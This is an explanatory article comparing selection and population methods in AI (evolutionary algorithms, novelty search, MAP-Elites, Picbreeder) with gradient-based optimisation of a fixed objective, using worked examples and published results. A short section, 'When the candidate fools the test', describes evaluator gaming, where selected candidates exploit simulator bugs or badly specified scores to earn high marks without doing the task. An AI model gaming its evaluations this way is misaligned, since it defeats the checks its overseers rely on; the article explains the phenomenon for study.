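# Selection and population methods in AI compared with optimising a fixed objective

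## How selection differs from optimising a fixed objective

Selection methods in artificial intelligence (AI) produce many variants of a system, compare how well they perform, and make the next variants from the ones that did well. In most machine learning, engineers instead choose a measure of success, such as the size of a model's errors, and repeatedly adjust one model to improve that measure. They usually do this with gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) in the direction that most reduces the error.

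The idea of selection comes from Darwin. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace its use in automated problem solving to the 1950s. In the 1960s three groups built their own versions: Fogel's evolutionary programming, Holland's genetic algorithms, and the evolution strategies of Rechenberg and Schwefel. These developed separately for about fifteen years. In the early 1990s researchers came to treat them as variants of one technique and added genetic programming, which evolves computer programs.

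### One task, two procedures

For example, a model might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the length of the ride in kilometres by a single number, w. The records hold two rides, one of 1 kilometre for 2 euros and one of 2 kilometres for 4 euros. The right value is w = 2, so a procedure's progress towards it is easy to follow. The objective is the squared error summed over both rides, (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)², which simplifies to 5(w − 2)².

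Gradient descent holds one value of w at a time.

1. Start somewhere, say at w = 0, where the error is 20.
2. Compute the slope of the error at that point. The slope is 10(w − 2), so here it is −20, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the error.
3. Move w against the slope, by the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat. The next values are 1.5 and 1.75, and the error falls from 20 to 5, then 1.25, then 0.31.

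An evolutionary loop, following the general scheme that Eiben and Schoenauer give, holds several values.

1. Create a starting population at random, say 0, 1, 3.5 and 5.
2. Test every candidate. The errors are 20, 5, 11.25 and 45.
3. Select parents. Here the best two, 1 and 3.5, go through.
4. Vary them. Copy each parent with a small random change, which might give 1.4 and 2.9.
5. Test the newcomers. Their errors are 1.8 and 4.05.
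6. Let parents and offspring compete for the two places. The newcomers win both.
7. Go back to step 4. If the next copies are 1.2 and 2.3, with errors of 3.2 and 0.45, the survivors are 2.3 and 1.4.

Gradient descent does better here because the slope gives it a direction. The loop changes its candidates blindly, and it wasted a test on the move from 1.4 to 1.2. But the loop needs only each candidate's error, so it would work just as well with no information about how the errors were calculated. Its best value, 2.3, descends from 3.5, which ranked second in the first round. A search that kept only the best candidate would have discarded 3.5. That would have done little harm with taxi fares, because the line of candidates that began at 1 was also approaching 2.

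Biologists and programmers call the score used to rank candidates "fitness". Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) hold that evolution can happen in any physical medium where replication, variation and selection occur together. Their paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collects stories from researchers who run this process on computers.

### Three choices

The two procedures above differ in how new values arise and in how many survive, but they share a standard of success. People who compare such procedures often attribute the effect of one of these three features to another.

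Variants can come from random change, as in the taxi loop, or from recombination, which mixes parts of two parents. Gradient descent can also produce them, if each member of a population trains between rounds of selection. Language models are a newer source. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, point out that a model trained on human writing can produce sensible variations of an existing example and judge which ones look interesting, so it can both generate variants and help select them. Some methods fall between selection and optimising a fixed objective. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) classes evolution strategies as a population method, but they combine the many random changes they test into one update that approximates a gradient.

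A search may keep one candidate, a fixed-size population, or a growing archive from which it can branch again. The number it keeps can differ from the number it tests. For example, evolution strategies test many altered copies of a network in each round but carry a single network forward.

The standard of success can be fixed, changing or absent. Lehman and colleagues compare a fixed standard to horse breeding, where the breeder knows which trait to enhance, and a program can apply the same preference automatically. In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also changing, so the fitness function changes continuously (Miikkulainen, 2026, *Open-ended Neuroevolution*). Researchers hope this will lead to an arms race, but according to *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the contestants often settle into mediocrity, cycle through the same behaviours,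 or become so unequal in strength that neither learns from the other. When there is no standard, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves persist.

Ten systems fall on these three scales as follows.

| System | Source of variants | Candidates kept | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search (robot in a maze) | Random change | Population, plus an archive of behaviours | No goal; a novelty score that moves |
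| Picbreeder (website for breeding images) | Random change and recombination | Public archive | Absent; visitors choose by taste |
| POET (agents and obstacle courses) | Random change to courses; evolution strategies for agents | Population of pairs | Moving |
| Population based training (neural networks) | Gradients, plus random change to training settings | Population | Fixed |
| StarCraft league (game-playing agents) | Gradients | Current and past players | Moving |
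| Evolution strategies | Random change, pooled into one update | One | Fixed |
| Digital organisms that played dead | Random change | Population | No target; the experimenter adds a fixed test |
| Language models that set their own problems | Gradients | A problem setter and a solver | Moving |
| AlphaEvolve (programs) | Language-model edits | Archive | Fixed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (coding agents) | Language-model edits to their own code | Archive | Fixed |

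### Two comparisons under one name

Four of these systems use selection to pursue a fixed objective, and two of the three with a moving standard train by gradients throughout. "Selection versus optimisation" can therefore mean comparing search methods on the same target, such as evolution strategies and gradient training on one task, or comparing targets under the same search method. In an example of the second comparison, two evolutionary loops breed the same kind of robot controller, but one ranks controllers by closeness to the goal and the other by how new their behaviour is. If ranking by novelty wins, that is not evidence that evolution beats gradient descent, because both loops use evolution.

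De Jong's *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers* is an early objection to treating selection and optimisation as the same activity. A plain genetic algorithm replaces its population every generation, so it can permanently lose the best candidate it has found. It also lacks what De Jong calls a "killer instinct". If scores run from 0 to 100 and most of the population is above 99, the gap between 99.988 and 100 barely affects which candidates reproduce. Following Holland, De Jong prefers to describe the algorithm as a way to collect as much total reward as possible over many uncertain trials. Engineers can turn it into an optimiser by always keeping the best candidate so far, or by ranking candidates so that small differences count, but results about the original algorithm may not apply to the modified one.

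Juels and Wattenberg's *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* tested simple hill climbing on two problems to which other researchers had applied genetic algorithms: learning a logic circuit called the 11-multiplexer, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Hill climbing, which tries random changes to a candidate instead of breeding a population, matched or beat the genetic algorithms on both, so neither problem needed a population.

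### An objective that points the wrong way

The argument for changing the target is that an objective can be deceptive, meaning that its score improves along paths that lead away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but does not free them. To escape, a person must first push them together, which seems to make matters worse.

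An example with four-bit strings shows the same thing exactly. Each string scores 3 minus the number of ones it contains, except 1111, which scores 4. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* discusses this function. A steepest climber checks the four strings that differ from its own by one bit, moves to the best of them if that improves the score, and stops when none does.

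| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Score | The climber's next move | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | None; every neighbour scores 2 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Drop the one | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | Drop a one | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Add the last one | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | None | 1111 |

From 0101, for example, the climber goes to 0100 or 0001 and then to 0000, gaining a point each time. So 11 of the 16 starting strings (1 + 4 + 6) end at 0000, which differs from the best string in every bit.

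Wilson, writing about problems that suit genetic algorithms, asks whether it is fair to compare a population with a single climber when N climbers could start from N random points. On this function, each climber has a 5 in 16 chance of reaching 1111, so ten independent climbers would all fail only about 2% of the time. There are also only 16 strings, few enough to list them all.

The difficulty becomes serious when a string contains many such groups. *iBOA* (2008) tests an algorithm that learns how bits depend on one another. The score is the sum of the scores of separate four-bit groups, and the algorithm is not given their positions. With ten groups, the string has 40 bits, one best solution and 1,023 false peaks. A climber reaches the best solution only if it starts on the right side of all ten groups, and the chance of that is (5/16)¹⁰, or about one in 113,000.

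A population may also fail to escape. Across the 16 strings, those that begin with 0 average 1.5 points and those that begin with 1 average 1.125. Strings that begin with 00 average 2, against 1.25 for 11, and strings that begin with 000 average 2.5, against 2 for 111. Selection for high-scoring bits, pairs or triples therefore favours zeros, and ones score higher only when all four bits are considered together. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020), which uses the general version of the function for groups of any size, reports that ordinary genetic algorithms converge quickly on the deceptive peaks. Adding more candidates is only a partial remedy if the same misleading score ranks them.

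Goldberg originally defined deception, in 1987, as this situation, where small building blocks that look good separately combine into something that is not the best. Lehman and Stanley use the word more loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary search fails to reach the goal in reasonable time because the score misdirects it. They argue that some ambitious goals may be practically unreachable for any method that relies on the objective alone. Researchers disagree about how much deception matters. Whitley concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some deception in them, while Grefenstette thought the notion overrated. De Jong adds that a search can be useful without finding the best solution. In the four-bit example, 0000 still earns three points out of four. A score like that would be enough for many engineering purposes, but not when the robot has to get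 out of the maze.

### When the candidate fools the test

In this field, "deception" can also mean that a candidate earns a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. This differs from the four-bit example, where every score is correct and 1111 is the best string, but it is hard for the search to reach. Suppose a researcher scores simulated robots by how far they travel, and a bug in the simulator lets one slide along without taking a step. The search has found a robot that scores well but does not walk.

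The general term for this is evaluator gaming. Candidates don't need to intend it, since selection keeps whatever scores well. Lehman and colleagues gathered 90 stories from people who work with digital evolution and published 32 of them. Two of their four categories cover badly specified scores and the exploitation of unknown bugs.

Designers can tell a deceptive objective from a faulty evaluator by asking whether they would want the highest-scoring candidate. The objective is deceptive if they would want it but the search cannot reach it, and the evaluator needs repair if they would not. A more thorough search helps with a deceptive objective but tends to make the problems of a faulty evaluator worse, because it finds loopholes that a weaker search would have missed.

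### Diversity collapse

Selection removes differences between candidates, and variation adds new ones. When selection removes them much faster than variation adds them, the population fills with near copies and the search starts to repeat itself. This is called diversity collapse, or premature convergence, the older term that Eiben and Schoenauer use. They observe that the advantages of having many candidates then disappear, but all the candidates still have to be tested.

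In the extreme case of selection with no variation, De Jong notes that a population of N fairly quickly becomes N copies of the best member it started with. In the taxi example, the population would become four copies of w = 1, and the error would stay at 5. Mutation and recombination only partly prevent this. When De Jong ran a genetic algorithm on a function with a single peak, more than half of the gene pool had become uniform after several hundred generations, while new variation kept the rest changing. On landscapes with several peaks, the population usually converges on one of the higher peaks, though not always the highest.

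Convergence is a problem only if it happens before the population finds the right answer, when it can be almost permanent. Once every candidate has 0000 in the same group, recombination can only produce 0000 there, and every one-bit mutation in the group lowers the score. If selection removes those mutants, the group can escape only if all four bits flip in a single copy. At a mutation rate of one bit in 40, that happens in a given group about once in 2.6 million copies.

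Miikkulainen argues that engineers use small populations and strong selection because they want quick results. This works on well-defined problems but may miss solutions on other problems. Common remedies are to raise the mutation rate and to penalise candidates that resemble others. Lehman and Stanley doubt that these are enough when local optima are very common, or when candidates with different code behave alike.

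### What each approach offers

Gradients are useful because each test provides more information. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that for a model with n parameters, computing the score yields one number, while computing the gradient yields n numbers, one for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes only a constant factor more computation than computing the score. The method runs the calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards through them to find how much each parameter contributed. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the factor below six, and typically at two to three, however many parameters there are. The main drawback is the memory needed to store the intermediate results.

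A method that uses only scores can need many more tests than one that uses gradients. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions of n parameters and exact scores, Gasnikov and colleagues report that it needs about n times as many, and that no score-only method can avoid this factor over a wide range of accuracies. Noise or a different geometry changes the figure. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with around a billion parameters, which would be impractical if the full factor applied. The worst-case result is mathematically valid, but it is a poor guide to this particular task. One hypothesis in the survey, offered for a similar method, is that far fewer than n directions matter in practice.

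Selection has its clearest advantage where no gradient exists. Gasnikov and colleagues mention scores that come from a physical measurement or from another company's simulation software, where there is no accessible calculation to differentiate. Program source code also lacks a gradient, because replacing one line with another is a discrete change, though one can still run the result.

The other promise of selection is that it can keep candidates that a single path would discard. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep weaker coding agents in an archive because better ones may later descend from them. Dropping the fixed target altogether widens the search further, but Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that it also removes a known reward, which gives people some basis for predicting what a system will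 tend to do.

Keeping a population also takes more computation. Eiben and Schoenauer attribute 99% of the computation in most real problems to testing candidates. A round that tests a hundred new candidates therefore takes nearly a hundred times as much computation as a round that tests one, so a population's better result means little unless the single-candidate method was given the same total computation.

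## Searching a maze for new behaviour instead of the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze, using two versions of a search that differed only in how they ranked the robots. One version ranked robots by how close they finished to the goal. The other, which they call novelty search, ignored the goal and ranked robots by how far they finished from where other robots had finished. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when robots were ranked by closeness to the goal.

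### The robot and the mazes

The robot moves around a flat map. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four wedge-shaped radar sensors show roughly where the goal lies. A neural network turns these readings into two outputs, one for steering and one for driving forwards or backwards. The robot has a fixed amount of time and succeeds if it finishes within five units of the goal.

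The search is for a network that can drive the robot, rather than for a route through the maze. Lehman and Stanley used an existing method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small, simple networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. NEAT also sorts the networks into species and reduces competition between them, which gives new structures time to improve. Both versions of the search used NEAT, so both already had a standard remedy for diversity collapse.

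The fitness score is f = b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Because this distance ignores walls, the score would be a good guide in an empty room but can mislead in a maze. Both mazes contain dead ends that lead towards the goal, so, as in the four-bit example, the score improves along a path that ends in the wrong place. In the medium maze, a robot can only beat the score of a dead end by weaving through a more difficult passage. In the hard maze, it must first travel through areas much further from the goal.

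### How to score novelty

The novelty of a robot is the average distance from its end point to the k nearest other end points:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's end point, regardless of the route it took, and μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier end points. In the maze experiment, k was 15 and "dist" was the squared straight-line distance.

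In this example, k = 3 and the goal is at (5, 9). Three earlier robots got stuck in a dead end below the goal, at (5, 7), (4, 7) and (5, 6), and a fourth never left the start at (0, 0). Two new robots are each compared with these four.

| New robot's end point | Distance to goal | Squared distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), in the dead end | 3.2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
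| (9, 2), in an unvisited corner | 8.1 | 32, 41, 50 | 41 |

The robot in the dead end scores higher on fitness, but the one in the corner scores much higher on novelty. Once a robot has reached the corner, stopping near it earns less novelty. A robot that stopped at (9, 3) would have scored 32.7 before any robot reached (9, 2), but afterwards it scores only 19.3 because it has a close neighbour.

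The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Create a population of 250 small networks.
2. Let each network drive the robot, and record where the robot stops.
3. Compute the novelty of each end point.
4. Add an end point to the permanent archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Breed new networks from those with the highest novelty, and return to step 2.
6. Stop when a robot finishes within five units of the goal.

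The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already covered. The goal does not affect which networks reproduce, although the program has to check whether a network has reached it to know when to stop.

### Results

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with a limit of 250,000 evaluations per run. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random scores, so that it selected parent networks at random.

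| Ranking | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, successful runs of novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average. Novelty search runs on the medium maze varied so much that the standard deviation, 20,447, was larger than the average for that maze, but the threefold difference between the methods was still statistically significant.

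The random control rules out the possibility that novelty search did well merely by spreading robots around the maze. On the hard maze, ranking robots by closeness to the goal did no better than chance. NEAT had the same settings throughout, so the difference comes from how the robots were scored.

Novelty search also produced smaller successful networks, averaging 24.6 connections on the medium maze, against 66.7 for those from fitness. Comparing every robot with a growing archive takes increasing computation, so Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 end points on the hard maze, with each new entry replacing the oldest. Novelty search still solved the maze in all 40 runs, about as quickly as without the cap.

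They also tried a two-legged walking robot, with 15 simulated seconds per attempt. Early controllers fall over, so selecting for distance picks those that fall the furthest, which has little to do with walking. Novelty search picks those that fall in a new way. Once the search has used up the simple ways to fall, a controller has to stay upright to do something new. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance travelled 6.8 metres.

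Lehman and Stanley had designed both mazes to be deceptive, so they may have been unusually favourable to novelty search. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) therefore tested the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, evolving small programs instead of neural networks and running each method ten times on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes and gained more from extra generations. But all the methods did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and they reliably solved few mazes with a route of more than 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley suggest that, past some level of difficulty, trying to reach one specific goal from a random starting point may be futile.

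### Removing the outer walls

Novelty search worked on the hard maze partly because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference.

In a closed maze, robots soon reach all the easy places. After that, a robot can earn a high novelty score only by getting around the next corner, which requires a network that can steer past walls. Without the walls, a robot can drive into empty space, where a slightly different heading gives it a new end point and as good a score as learning to take a difficult corner. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports more generally that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification,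 where no walls or laws of physics limit what a candidate can do.

The theoretical paper *Novelty search* offers a way to understand this by arguing that, in the long run, the method behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the set of all possible behaviours. In the maze, the robot's end points would then be spread evenly over all the floor it can reach. If the goal takes up one of 2,500 equal squares, a uniform sampler finds it about once in 2,500 tries. With a floor a hundred times larger and a goal of the same size, the sampler needs about 250,000 tries, the total allowed in a run on the closed maze.

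End points can't be sampled directly, because a programmer can only choose the weights of a network, and many different networks send the robot to the same few places. Random selection among networks solved the hard maze 4 times in 40. An even spread over end points is therefore a considerable achievement, even though a search method is usually supposed to beat random sampling.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, think that methods with an archive should be able to do better than uniform sampling, because the archive records where the search has been. Their objection is partly to a different claim, since they describe the uniformity as a property of the parameter space (the settings being varied), while the original argument was about behaviour. But they do identify a real inefficiency in their simulations, where a search builds an archive of points on an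 open plane by making small changes to existing points. Over time, most of the points lie in the interior, where a small change rarely leads anywhere new. Favouring recent additions when choosing which points to change speeds up the search, but favouring them too strongly leaves gaps.

Novelty search also appears to change the networks themselves. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) measured how widely and how evenly the mutated copies of a network spread over the possible outcomes. For the hard maze, they made 5,000 mutated copies of each network and counted how many squares of a 50-by-50 grid the copies reached. Both measures rose under novelty search and stayed high over 1,000 generations, even after the population had reached the edges of the maze. They attribute this to continual shifts in which areas are crowded or empty, which keep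 giving an advantage to networks whose offspring move around easily. Such a population should adapt more quickly if the goal is moved within the same space.

### Who decides what counts as new

The designer of a novelty search has to choose how to measure behaviour. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, which is closely related to the task of reaching a place. Doncieux and colleagues give the direction the robot faces at the end as an example of a bad choice for the same maze. A robot could produce every direction by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

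Lehman and Stanley tested several other measures of behaviour on the hard maze. In one test, they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave 400 numbers for each behaviour, and performance did not fall significantly. In another, they divided the maze into squares and treated all end points in a square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze with the worst of these grids, which had only 16 squares, but it took about three times as many evaluations. When they described behaviour by the fitness score alone, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then get the same description even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the right path, so the search can discard the one on the right path as a duplicate.

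Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, investigated this with a simpler problem. A point starts in one corner of a 100-by-100 grid and has to reach the opposite corner through small random changes. Novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average when the behaviour was the point's position. They then folded the grid along a diagonal, so that each position and its mirror image counted as the same behaviour.

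- Folded along the diagonal from start to goal, each position merges with one that is equally far from the goal. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations.
- Folded along the other diagonal, the start merges with the goal. Only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, each with a limit of two million evaluations.

Both folds leave the same number of distinct behaviours, so the size of the space cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on whether the merged candidates' descendants are about equally likely to succeed. Irrelevant detail also harmed the search. When the behaviour included two extra points unrelated to the task, 21 of 70 runs failed, and with three, 29 failed.

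In realistic problems, designers cannot calculate these prospects, and their intuitions may be wrong. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared measuring behaviour by the robot's final position alone with measuring it by eight positions along the way. The final position worked better in the medium maze, and the two measures did equally well in the hard maze. Eight positions worked better in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, a result they had not predicted. They conclude that finding a good measure of behaviour may be as difficult as solving the original problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes a similar criticism, that the diversity a search achieves depends on what its designer believes to be important.

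This criticism weakens the claim that novelty search does without objectives, but the designer still needs to know less than they would to write a fitness score. Kistemaker and Whiteson acknowledge that the designer only needs to know which features affect success, not how they affect it. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley had to know that position matters, but not that the route to the goal first leads away from it.

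### Whether novelty is an objective

Another objection is that the search still maximises a score, which is novelty. Lehman and Stanley reply that researchers in the field use "objective" for something that describes an area of the search space they want the search to reach. Novelty does not favour any particular area. It depends on what the search has already found, so it keeps changing, and the corner at (9, 2) in the example above is valuable only until robots start to arrive there.

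Bowman and Grindrod still see two "meta-objectives" in novelty search: to reach widely across the space and to leave no large holes in it. These aims conflict because, with a limited budget, going further out leaves less for filling in gaps. Someone also has to decide which space to search.

Whether novelty counts as an objective is largely a question of definition. The rule for calculating novelty is fixed before the search begins, but a behaviour's score can change as the search proceeds, so novelty counts as a moving standard. Lehman and Stanley removed the goal from selection but kept it in the robot's radar sensors and in the test for when to stop. Their choice to define behaviour by the robot's final position also reflects the goal. They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than searching for an objective.

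### Combining novelty with quality

Pure novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. A robot that reaches the goal clumsily scores the same for novelty as one that gets there efficiently, if both stop in the same place. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest using novelty to find approximate solutions and an objective to refine them. They report that when Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

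A program can combine novelty and fitness by adding the two scores together, treating them as separate goals, or running a novelty search first and a fitness search afterwards. It can also give a novelty score of zero to any candidate that falls below a minimum standard. In the maze without outer walls, for example, giving a score of zero to robots that left the maze would help.

Shahrzad, Hodjat and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation*, combined selection for performance with selection for novelty to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible input with as few comparators as possible. The problem is deceptive because reaching a better design may require going through networks that are larger or make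 mistakes. The method first picks twice as many good candidates as it needs, then keeps mainly those that differ most from the others. Switching this novelty step on and off at regular intervals led to the best known networks faster than leaving it on. It also produced a network for 20 inputs with 91 comparators, one fewer than the previous record.

Quality diversity searches for many different solutions, each the best of its kind. The designer provides a fitness function to measure how good a candidate is and a set of descriptors to measure what kind of candidate it is. Candidates compete only with others of the same kind.

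### MAP-Elites

The best-known quality diversity method is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). It divides the possible descriptor values into a grid and keeps one candidate, the elite, in each cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the algorithm in roughly these steps.

1. Generate some random candidates and put them in the grid.
2. Pick an elite at random and make a changed copy of it.
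3. Test the copy to find its fitness and its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever of the two has the higher fitness.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose an engineer wants a walking robot to go as fast as possible. The two descriptors are how much the robot uses its left legs and how much it uses its right legs. Each is either "high" or "low", so the grid has four cells. The search starts with two random gaits. One uses the legs on both sides heavily and moves at 12 centimetres per second, and the other relies on the left legs and moves at 5.

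| Parent's speed | Copy's left / right use | Copy's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | high / high | 10 | Discarded; the 12 is faster |
| 5 | low / high | 3 | Stored; the cell was empty |
| 3 | high / high | 15 | Replaces the 12 |
| 15 | high / low | 8 | Replaces the 5 |

The fastest gait, at 15 centimetres per second, descends from the slowest, at 3. A search that kept only the two fastest gaits would have discarded the slowest immediately, but here it survived because nothing else in the grid walked that way. After four rounds, the grid holds gaits at 15, 8 and 3 centimetres per second, and the low / low cell is still empty.

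The slower gaits can also be useful. If one of the right legs breaks, the gait at 15 may stop working, but the one at 8 hardly uses the right legs and may still work. In a 2015 experiment, a damaged robot recovered its gait using a map of this kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced MAP-Elites, explains that when the original behaviour fails, the robot can begin a new search from the map's collection of different, high-performing behaviours. If an optimiser had returned only the fastest gait, the robot would have to start from a gait that no longer works.

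The drawback is that the search has to fill the grid. With ten divisions per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million, and tests used on slow gaits can't be used to improve the fastest one. The designer still has to choose the descriptors, so the criticism of novelty search's behaviour measure applies here too. If the engineer had chosen body height and step length, the map might not have contained a gait that spares the right legs.

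The 2015 paper calls MAP-Elites a powerful optimiser, but warns that its data were preliminary and asks readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes quality diversity as effective where there are many separate good solutions, where the fitness score is deceptive, or where a system has to cope with change. An engineer can use this description to identify suitable problems, but not to judge how much better the method does on them than plain optimisation with the same budget. If the score is a reliable guide and one solution is enough, most of the effort spent filling the map is wasted.

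## Picbreeder and the attempt to re-evolve its images

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. They picked the ones they liked from a small set, and a program made altered copies for the next round. Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search with Joel Lehman, built the site with students in 2007, according to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026). The site as a whole had no goal, and visitors' taste guided selection as the novelty formula did in the maze. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,758 images that visitors published between 2008 and about 2016.

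One of the best-known Picbreeder images is a skull. When researchers later gave the same algorithm the skull as a target, none of its 20 attempts reproduced it.

### How visitors bred an image

Each image came from its own small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). For each pixel, the program gave the network the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the network returned a brightness and sometimes a colour. Each neuron applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A sine wave of the horizontal position makes stripes. A bell curve has the same values on both sides of its centre, so a pattern built only on it is symmetrical.

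A session went as follows.

1. The visitor started from a set of simple random networks or from an image that someone else had published, which was called branching.
2. The site showed 15 images.
3. The visitor selected one or more as parents.
4. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiment, made the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' networks and, if there were several parents, mixing them.
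5. The visitor repeated this until satisfied and then published an image for others to branch from.

Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, so the more elaborate images usually came from a chain of visitors. Stanley once selected a picture that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had become a racing car.

The skull image on Picbreeder took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace it back through images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and then something like a face with eyes and a mouth. None of the visitors who chose the early images could have known that a skull would descend from them, and they kept the crescent because they liked it.

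### Making targets of six images

Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to try to evolve each of six published images again, with the Picbreeder software and the same kind of network. This time, a program chose the parents by how closely they resembled the target. NEAT had already produced all six images, so a failure would not mean that the target was impossible to produce.

The program compared two pictures by the brightness of each pixel, on a grid of 128 by 128, and by the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For each of these values it computed

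difference = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

where c is the candidate's value and t is the target's. If E is the average difference, the fitness is 1 − E². A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted a run as a success if it scored above 0.75, which means an E below 0.5. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations, with 20 runs for each target.

| Target | Runs that succeeded | Average generations (original) | Functions (original) | Connections (original) |
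|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – (5) | – (9) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – (90) | – (25) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – (74) | – (23) | – (57) |

The fitness score itself worked. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT the correct wiring for the Simple image and left it only five connection weights to find. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

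They explain the failures by the ancestry of the Eye, which looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations. The one run that rediscovered the Eye went through images that did resemble it, and took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 in the original lineage. A more accurate measure of resemblance would not have helped, because it would have given the original ancestors even lower scores.

Woolley and Stanley offer a similar explanation for the oversized networks. Scoring networks by resemblance rewards any small patch that brings part of the picture closer to the target, so the network accumulates patches instead of a simple rule for the whole picture. But the sizes in the table hardly vary with the target. The ten failed skull runs they illustrate each ended with fewer than 30 connections, about half as many as the original skull and close to the average for the successful Crescent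 runs. NEAT's settings may have kept the networks near that size whatever the target was. If so, the Crescent networks were too large and the skull networks too small partly for the same reason, and size alone is weak evidence of patching.

### The argument against objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman built a general argument on results like these. The intermediate steps towards a modest goal usually resemble it, so scoring candidates by their closeness to the goal works well. The steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, which makes the score misleading, and nobody can correct it in advance without knowing the steps. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommend collecting whatever is interesting in its own right and seeing what it leads to.

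Thomas Sheppard, who now works on Stanley's team, gives an example from an internship at a synthetic diamond company. The company routinely threw away batches that looked poor. Sheppard kept analysing one odd batch, and Lila Sciences reports that the discarded samples turned out to be the ones the company needed.

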